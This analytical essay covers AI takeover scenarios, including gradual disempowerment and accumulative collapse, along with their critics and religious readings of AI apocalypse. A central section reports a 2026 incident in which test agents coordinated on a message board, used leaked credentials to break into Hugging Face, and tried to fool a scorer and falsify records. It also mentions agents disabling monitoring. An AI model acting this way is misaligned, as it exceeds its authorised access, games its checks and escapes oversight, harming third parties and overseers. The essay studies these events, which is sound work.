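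Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and sharing out the money would only move the problem, because people would depend on the state for income and lose their economic hold over it. Companies would also spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, and a country that held back might become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, though they think intervention is still possible. They don't estimate how likely the outcome is.

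### Slow decline and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive risk is that one abrupt event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk is that many smaller harms weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

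In her own scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments of every kind watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust what they hear can't agree on how to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation by itself.

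*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies slow decline and accumulated collapse together as unintentional risks that involve many systems and have no single defining event. But Kasirzadeh's world breaks down, while the world Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep running very well, but not for people's benefit. After a collapse like the one in 2040, AI systems wouldn't be directing anything, so it would be an existential catastrophe to which AI contributed, but not an AI takeover.

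Such a collapse may also not be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would last.

### Is it a takeover?

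The scenario of Kulveit and colleagues doesn't need a machine with an aim at odds with human control (the first of the five requirements) or a plan for winning. Most objections to the paperclip maximiser therefore don't apply, because the scenario doesn't depend on whether a machine could have real desires or whether a clever one would question its goal. The systems don't need to coordinate either, because competition pushes thousands of separate firms and agencies in the same direction. People also give the systems the means to act, as they did in R.U.R. when they armed the robots.

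Upkeep, however, matters more here than in any of the earlier stories. Sable needs human workers only until its robots are ready. In the gradual scenario, people keep some bargaining power while they are still needed to repair the power lines, so disempowerment is complete only when machines can do practically everything, including physical work. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, expects automation to spread until it covers enough industries to sustain an economy without people. His personal estimate is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually give up control and die out as a result, on top of other risks from AI.

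Bales would not call this a takeover, because the AI systems don't seize anything. Under the broader definition used in this report, there are two doubts about whether it counts. One is whether people lose control against their wishes, given that somebody chose every step. I think they do, as with overfishing, where each crew chooses to catch more but nobody wants an empty sea.

The other question is whether the machines or their owners would hold the power. If ten shareholders directed all the machines, those ten people would rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect the owners to lose control too, because AI systems would work too fast, and in ways too complex, for anyone to oversee. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landowners, who entered the Industrial Revolution rich and lost their power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people, who could own property and sit in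 Parliament. "Takeover" therefore fairly describes only the last stage of the scenario, when even the owners can't change course.

### Kind masters and missing masters

Machines that ended up in control might treat people well. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023) replies in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. He relies on Pettit's view that a power nobody can check makes people unfree even if its holder never uses it.

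Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might preserve our freedom. It might interfere only for our own good, but so might a benevolent dictator. It might ask what we wanted and then do it, but Sparrow answers that citizens are free under a government only because they could ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Its designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm us, but it could still do so if it wanted to. We would be free only if it were unable to turn against us. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and is unsure whether something with such fixed desires would count as an agent.

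Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that the same reasoning applies to God, whom nobody could overthrow either. Anyone who hopes God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents, so a machine might be an agent even if it couldn't want to harm us. The comparison with God won't trouble someone who thinks an all-powerful God would be a master. But it suggests that many people would accept such a master if the benefits were great enough, and Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become pets.

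His argument is about a single superintelligence, and the gradual scenario may not contain one. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) allows the dominating agent to be a group, but requires it to know that it has the power to interfere, which rules out a market. If thousands of AI systems, each following its own instructions, priced people out of their homes, those people would be more like victims of a drought than like slaves.

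Companies and governments are collective agents, though, so they can use AI to dominate people. The government in the invented country would do so if its citizens could no longer check it. Maas (2025), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that this kind of problem already exists, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems that ineffective regulation leaves unaccountable. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a similar threat from the algorithms behind advertising and social media. Both works attribute the power to the AI or the algorithms, but on Pettit's definition it would be more accurate to attribute it to the companies that run them.

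Companies and governments might therefore dominate people for most of the scenario, but that domination might end once directors and ministers also lost control, even though everyone would be worse off. Disenfranchisement, Bales's term for losing influence over where civilisation goes, describes that final stage better.

### Would people let it happen?

In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out how society would respond. His main examples are Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He says that both contain only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and no negative feedback, which works like a thermostat turning the heating down when a room gets too warm. People in these scenarios watch the disaster approach without meaningful opposition.

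Jedlička thinks people would fight, as they have in the past. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage models by planting bad data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a bloc of "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence. The division could deepen as some people grow fond of AI companions and others resent machines that seem to run their lives. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to take different paths because their institutions differ,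 which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

Jedlička calls the most dramatic response a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI transforms the world, usually by rapidly improving itself. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect that threshold. Suppose voters came to believe that AI would take every office job within two years, and elected a government that seized the data centres. The upheaval would come before the technology, and might prevent it, even if the voters were wrong about the two years. Jedlička counts only responses strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI, not every protest or delay. But he gives no way to tell beforehand whether a response will be that strong, and he accepts that the timing is hard to predict, so the term is more useful for describing such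 an upheaval than for forecasting one.

He is a little unfair to both papers. Kasirzadeh includes protests and riots, and her diagram of the path to collapse allows for partial recoveries. Still, resistance in her story mostly makes matters worse. When citizens object to surveillance, for example, governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue and compulsory human oversight, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

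A better reply to Jedlička is that resistance works largely because the other side needs the people resisting. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios couldn't yet make their programmes without them. The Luddites faced soldiers, who can change sides. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, people would have more reason to revolt and less chance of succeeding. They would have to act before that happened, but a gradual change offers few obvious moments to begin. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

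His point about different countries partly answers this, because people in a cautious country could see what happened in a reckless one and stop in time. Whether stopping would be practical depends on how far behind their country would fall, and nobody has measured that. His critique makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would keep their power if nobody needed their work.

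### Who makes the decisions?

Stories about a paperclip maximiser direct attention to the machine's goals and the engineers who set them, while the gradual version directs it to employers, tax systems and owners. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to consider restricting what AI systems can own, and to measure how much of the economy these systems account for. Kasirzadeh wants a network of regulators to watch for harms that add up, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also wants researchers who study present harms, such as surveillance, to work with those who study extinction, and her scenario gives both groups a reason to. It would take evidence from their research or funding to show whether the scenario has brought them together.

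Sparrow suspects that the debate about friendly AI suits its funders, because asking whether a future machine will be kind distracts from the power that technology companies already have. He notes that the investor Peter Thiel's foundation has funded MIRI, and that Elon Musk has funded the Future of Life Institute, another group concerned with existential risk. His suspicion fits the gradual story less well, because that story treats corporate power as part of the danger.

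Jedlička objects that the story still makes technology the main actor. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The wording of these accounts sometimes supports him. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists "AI displaces human labour" as an event, a phrase that leaves out the employer. Kulveit and colleagues do mention companies and states, but describe them as following incentives and say that those that resist will eventually lose their place to those that don't.

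That could be true and still give a director who dismisses her staff the convenient excuse that a competitor would have done the same. The excuse is stronger for a small firm with hundreds of rivals than for one of the few companies that build the leading models, because the directors of those companies can lobby for or against the rules they compete under. Busman and Alquist have much the same dispute in R.U.R., where Busman blames demand and Alquist blames the managers.

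## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and how it was told

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had not told them to. The attack was far from a takeover, but unlike Sable's victory, it really happened, so we can compare what people said about it with a record of events.

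Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, a non-profit group that studies the risks of advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, a similar group. The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents at work, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

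### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well an AI system can hack. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without many of the safeguards in its public products. It did not intend the agents to reach the internet or communicate with one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

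The agents had begun communicating two months earlier. On 12 May, during training, one left a note on an internal OpenAI system asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the system became an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of the system in early July didn't know about the board. Their repairs accidentally erased it, and testing resumed.

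On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise started a new board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July, and by the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company said the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that seemed connected with this test or a similar one. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the METR investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol,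 a model the public could already use.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Agents were still active inside OpenAI's network. By 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI staff to investigate, these agents had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and disclosed the link the next day. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

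### What the incident shows about takeover

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI (2026) first said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, but METR found that they had attacked it mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. They had also read the paper that describes the test, and expected the scorer to check how they had got the flags. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

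METR's evidence about the agents' motives is their "chain of thought", the text a model produces while working through a task. This text may not reveal everything that drives a model's behaviour. Taken at face value, it contains little sign of a wish to escape human control, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. This resembles the danger Bostrom described, in which a machine with a narrow goal overrides limits set by humans because they obstruct that goal.

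The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence, since agents working on different exercises began collecting credentials and access that might help with any of them. The support is limited because the exercises all involved hacking and used the same scorer. Some agents also acted against self-preservation by ending their own runs to gather information for the others, in some cases because they thought they had already spoiled their chance of passing.

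The agents could plan beyond the exercise. Müller and Cannon had asked why a machine that could step outside its task wouldn't also question the task, and a few of these agents did. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Others raised the same objection and carried on. An agent that had hesitated to harm a real company went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Being able to state a moral objection didn't reliably change what these models did, which fits Häggström's side of that argument better. The agents also planned poorly in places, spending days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. In all the cases METR saw of agents trying to falsify records of their actions, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people.

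The models could act only in limited ways. They could run commands on other people's computers and copy data, but neither account mentions them controlling machinery or money. Their behavior also depended on the test leaving out the instructions and controls of OpenAI's public product. When OpenAI later repeated the test with these included, it measured a more than hundredfold drop in the models' tendency to break into infrastructure.

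The incident is better evidence on coordination than any of the earlier cases. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. The agents developed shared signals for pausing or vetoing an action. Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. The alliance was unplanned and grew because many agents were stuck on the same kind of problem. Most of them were copies of one model, which probably helped, as a common factory helped Čapek's robots. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. METR can't tell how much the cooperation helped them overall, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it studied.

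Nothing in the incident shows that the agents could maintain themselves or keep control of anything for long. They were runs of a program on computers that people paid for and maintained. On 12 July many runs stopped at once, including every central coordinator METR had identified, and the attack soon faded. METR couldn't discover why the runs stopped. A week later OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs, and then restricted access to the research model. People could have switched the agents off at any time, but for weeks nobody with the authority to do so understood that there was a reason to.

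### The machines, the company or the test

Much of the coverage used sentences that attributed the action to the machines rather than to anyone at OpenAI. The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) was subtitled "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue*, quotes The Hill's report that "some of its AI agents went rogue". The Associated Press still used this form in November, when Boone (2026) wrote in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's system had "hacked into another company on its own".

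Other accounts made OpenAI the subject. On the day of the two reports, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". By then, a coalition of 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* begins its account with "OpenAI released an experimental artificial intelligence model". This wording names a responsible party but is inaccurate, because OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage.

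A third group blamed the design of the test. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote that "the 'attacker' was OpenAI!", because the company had switched off controls to measure what its models could do. The social scientist Hannes Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* went further, saying that OpenAI had turned off "all of the model's safety mechanisms". That is too strong, because OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, although the block failed. If the test was at fault, some responsibility also falls on the people who wrote impossible exercises.

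Some reports combined these versions. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) described the company as endangering the public "when its agents went rogue". OpenAI's wording changed too. In July the company wrote that "the models identified and exploited" a flaw and that safeguards "were intentionally not enabled", but it did not say who had decided this. By late August it wrote that "we did not extend the powerful safeguards" to all internal tests, and that the incident should never have happened. It still described the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed".

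### Does talk of rogue machines protect the company?

Several critics think the first kind of sentence lets OpenAI escape blame. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel summed up the company's message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that the framing is convenient because it credits the models with an autonomy or intent they don't have. She says this lets the company disclaim responsibility while making its products look extremely powerful.

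*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that an active verb, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", invites readers to see its subject as someone who acts on purpose. The paper suggests only that grammar may strengthen a tendency people already have. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, discusses a more extreme example, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the two reports as the rise and fall of agent "civilizations", with brave comrades and a leader like Alexander the Great. She objects that there is no evidence the agents felt anything, and that the drama distracts from the people at OpenAI, who she says had noticed warning signs months earlier but not acted on them.

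Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of management's decisions could end up building the company's defence. The METR investigation gives this worry some basis. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR studied what the agents did and wrote, but not whether the safeguards were adequate or how well OpenAI had responded. The fullest independent account is therefore about the agents, while much of what the public knows about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI. METR had its own reasons for this focus, since most of its questions resembled ones it had earlier proposed for investigating any such incident.

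The choice of subject could also matter in court. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, the company would be liable, argues the law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. But the law treats an AI agent very differently, at least for now. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, thinks a criminal case would probably fail because prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI was at least reckless. A civil claim for negligence is more promising and would depend largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. "No human directed it" is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, but the company could still have been careless.

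So far, talk of rogue agents hasn't stopped officials from investigating OpenAI. By 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues had listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. A public-interest law group had already sued the company on 29 September. The group claims that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

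California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. He calls the attack the "predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" and wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of those cases public. These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta also points to OpenAI's admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

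Bonta can accept that the agents acted by themselves and still blame OpenAI. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the complaint's description of models that "do not behave predictably" and can take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions". Bonta uses this as evidence against the company, arguing that OpenAI knew it and ran the tests anyway. Talk of autonomous machines therefore helps a company only if people also believe that nobody could have expected the behaviour. OpenAI would have trouble claiming that, since Bonta says it has warned about AI cyberattacks for almost ten years. If a court agrees with him, those warnings will have helped the case against the company.

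### What happens if the agents are left out

Some critics of the word "rogue" also play down what the agents did. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (2026), the journalist Eoin Higgins says that AI can't take independent actions. A month later, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he wrote that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking" but "were not properly restricted". Cools said that the system had followed its instructions. But OpenAI had instructed the agents to break into a test program, and they broke into another company. They also discussed at length how to make cheating look legitimate. Fortune (2026) ran a headline saying that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but agents wrote during the attack that it was probably unauthorised. John Searle would deny that they literally knew anything, but even a functional description has to include that they produced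 these objections and continued.

In *Going rogue*, Häggström defends the word "rogue" against a commentator who was wary of it because the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own. Häggström agrees that they hadn't, but finds this misleading as reassurance, because the paperclip maximiser destroys humanity while pursuing the goal it was given. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means malicious goals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond wants to reserve "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. By that definition, these agents were only misbehaving. Hammond's usage seems the most helpful, because it gives the event that takeover stories describe its own name.

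Leaving the agents out of the story also makes it harder to prevent another attack, because a better-sealed test environment wouldn't fix problems in how they were trained. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced some of the cheating. The company is therefore still responsible, since it chose how to train the agents. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but it wasn't running on these tests.

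## AI futures read as religious apocalypse

Sceptics can quickly dismiss an AI takeover story by calling it religion. They call the technological singularity "the rapture of the geeks", after the belief that Christ will lift the faithful to heaven.

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci worked out this comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He studied popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both predict that machines will become vastly more intelligent than people. They predict that people will then join the machines by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers. Both expect people to want this, so it isn't a takeover in the sense used here. But Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky fear much the same kind of machine, so the comparison might apply to them too.

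### Moravec and Kurzweil beside the ancient texts

Geraci finds three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: alienation in the world, a longing for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. In a later article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he matches these and some related features to particular passages in ancient sources, including 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation.

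| Feature | In the ancient texts | In Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and mortal. For Moravec, the worst thing about death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" |
| An end that is near and certain | God has decided the outcome and will act soon | Technology evolves towards the singularity at an exponential rate, which Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns |
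| A new world | God establishes a kingdom free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and turn the "dumb" matter of the universe into intelligence |
| New bodies | People tainted by sin receive glorified, angelic bodies | People move into robots, and later "a virtual body will do just fine" (Kurzweil) |
| Resurrection | The dead rise | Future minds simulate the dead so exactly that each copy is as good as the original |

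Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends and the New Jerusalem appears. Moravec expects a period of "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden, before people give up biological life. Kurzweil invites the comparison by calling his work a "spiritual quest" and writing about the need for a new religion.

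### Where the match is loose

Moravec and Kurzweil give God's role to evolution, and their futures include no divine judgment. They divide the world into mind and body, whereas the ancient texts divide it into good and evil, and the problem they want to overcome is the slowness of the brain. Moravec's uploaded minds eventually do without bodies, unlike Paul's risen believers. Other writers whom Geraci groups with them don't accept the whole scheme either. Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

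Some of the features are also so general that they fit projects nobody would call religious. The campaigners who eradicated smallpox by 1980 said that the disease was making innocent people suffer, that its end was near, and that people whose bodies had been altered by vaccination would live in a world without it.

Geraci also claims that these beliefs spread because of the West's apocalyptic tradition. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and where the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. The contrast makes religious influence plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci himself says the subject needs much more data.

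Stories of doom resemble religious apocalypse even less. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, kills the righteous along with the wicked, and no kingdom of God follows. A better biblical model is the prophet who warns a city. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city in forty days; they repented, and he spared it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise want readers to support a treaty to prevent the disaster they predict, whereas religious apocalypses usually describe an ending that God has already fixed.

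In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) compare today's "AI prophets" with these older figures. They count Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the AI prophets. They argue that such speakers repeat biblical patterns without noticing, and that this gives their words authority. For instance, they read Harari's warning that AI could turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" as an echo of Jeremiah, who looked to the heavens and saw no light.

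That parallel is good, but others are weak. Lagerkvist and colleagues treat Altman's phrase "we'll see in the coming years" as the language of a seer, though they admit it may sound commonplace. When Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that the biblical prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as signs of being one, it is hard to see what would count against the theory. They also found much of their material by searching for AI together with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", so it can't be used to estimate how common such language is. They say they didn't aim for a comprehensive survey.

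### What the stories do for believers

According to Lagerkvist and colleagues, such stories create a sense of unity, explain what is happening and why, and tell people who they are. Geraci makes a similar claim about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology. He borrows the term "authentic fake" from the historian David Chidester, who uses it for fraudulent practices that still serve the functions of a religion, such as building a community and giving people's lives meaning.

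The anthropologist Beth Singler observed believers directly at a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. There were 50 to 60 people in the room, most of them young men. One speaker said there was a strong ethical duty to eliminate suffering, and that new technology might make it possible to redesign people to be happier from birth. He told his audience, mostly students and young academics, that writing journal articles wasn't enough.

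Singler found despair on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to build it. It could punish even the dead by torturing simulated copies of them. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Others noticed that the argument resembled Pascal's wager, which holds that it is prudent to believe in God because the stakes are infinite, and some said they had already heard about such punishment at Sunday school.

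Singler thinks anxiety lies behind both the hope and the despair, and that both work like prophecy, condemning the present and calling for action. Her examples show how this could help people cope with a crisis. The conference promised its audience a new world and a part in bringing it about. Roko's story also marked out a group, but more cruelly, because it threatened only those who had heard it.

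Evidence from two small groups can't show how widespread these effects are. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, 84 per cent of those who answered the question about religion had no religious views. When Singler suggested at the conference that the group's search for an ultimate good sounded like talk about God, people strongly denied it. Their denial doesn't refute her, because a belief can serve a function that people don't recognise. But a trade union or a football club can also provide meaning and membership, so finding these effects doesn't show that a belief is a religion. Some people suspected that Roko's story was a way of raising money for AI research, but Yudkowsky's attempt to suppress it makes that less likely.

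There is some evidence of influence outside these groups. In 2007 the Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress cited Kurzweil in a report on nanotechnology and gave the possibility of a singularity as a reason the technology mattered so much. Geraci says that lobbying by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research, but he doesn't show that Congress would have spent less without them.

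### One family of beliefs?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that the hope of a machine utopia and the fear of extinction belong to one family of ideologies. They call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism and cosmism are smaller futurist movements close to transhumanism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind the race to build human-level AI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

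*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, describes how promising a better future makes the fear of losing it more urgent. In 2002 Bostrom defined existential risk to include any failure to reach "technological maturity", so staying as we are could count as a catastrophe. Strong longtermists add that the future could hold an enormous number of happy lives, many of them in machines. If it could hold 8 quadrillion, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8 billion lives on average, as many as there are people today.

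This explains how someone can both long for superintelligence and dread it. Altman, for example, wrote in 2022 that AI and other technologies would let us cure all diseases and "build new realities", and the next year he signed a warning about extinction from AI.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes these beliefs as only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. It seems too broad to predict what people want, since it covers both Kurzweil, who welcomes the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who wants a treaty to prevent superintelligence. Grba acknowledges that effective altruism isn't uniform and that it began with problems such as global health and poverty. People can also fear extinction without holding any of the seven beliefs, for example because they don't want a machine to kill their children.

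The apocalyptic label is more useful for asking why wealthy donors have funded research on extinction rather than something else. Ali (2019) gives a different answer about whom such fears serve. He says that Geraci overlooked race, and interprets talk of existential risk as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance. Either account would need evidence about what donors and institutions did. Neither would show how likely a takeover is, because inferring that from a belief's origins would be the genetic fallacy.

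### Does an apocalyptic story have to be false?

In his 2010 article, Geraci says that Moravec and Kurzweil's theology deserves scrutiny whether or not its predictions are accurate, and he avoids concluding that the two men are wrong. Grba goes further and claims that in many stories about superintelligence, one can replace "superintelligence" with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning.

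It is fair to test AI stories by asking whether they would read much the same with God in place of the machine, and some passages fail. Kurzweil's remark that the universe will wake up would read much the same if God woke it. But the central argument about the paperclip maximiser passes, because the machine's reason for resisting shutdown would make no sense for a miracle or an all-powerful deity. The argument may still be wrong, but people can examine the mechanism it proposes.

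Warnings about nuclear war show why the form of a story is a poor guide to its truth. In July 1945 President Truman wrote in his diary that the atomic bomb might be the fire destruction prophesied after Noah and his ark. Later warnings also resembled religious apocalypse: they described a corrupt world, a judgement that could come at any moment, and a small group of scientists who understood what others didn't. Some preachers identified nuclear war with the battle of Armageddon. But thousands of warheads were ready to launch, and a full exchange would have killed a vast number of people however anyone described it.

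The comparison with nuclear war shows only that calling a warning apocalyptic doesn't change the evidence for it. The evidence for AI takeover is still weaker, because nobody could doubt after Hiroshima that nuclear weapons worked, while no AI has taken over anything larger than part of a company's computer network.

### Counting the failed predictions

Geraci makes a stronger argument in *Engineering Prophecies*, one that doesn't rest only on the resemblance to religious stories. He observes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asks why we should believe the latest ones. He grants that Moravec and Kurzweil have more to go on than a dream, since progress in computing is measurable, but objects that their graphs can't allow for surprises and that exponential growth can't last. Writing in 2018, he thought Moravec's vision looked hardly closer than it had in the 1980s. Kurzweil was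 then leading a team at Google that worked on suggested replies to emails. Nobody has uploaded a mind since, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were far more capable than that email software.

A record of failed warnings should lower our starting estimate that a new one is true, and evidence can then raise it. Suppose that only one in a hundred warnings of catastrophe has come true. Evidence ten times as likely to exist if a new warning is true as if it is false would raise that warning's probability from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and evidence a hundred times as likely would raise it to about 50 per cent. The record is therefore a reason to demand more evidence, but it can't settle whether a new warning is true. If five in a hundred warnings had come true, the weaker evidence would give a probability of about 34 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on how one counts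 past warnings.

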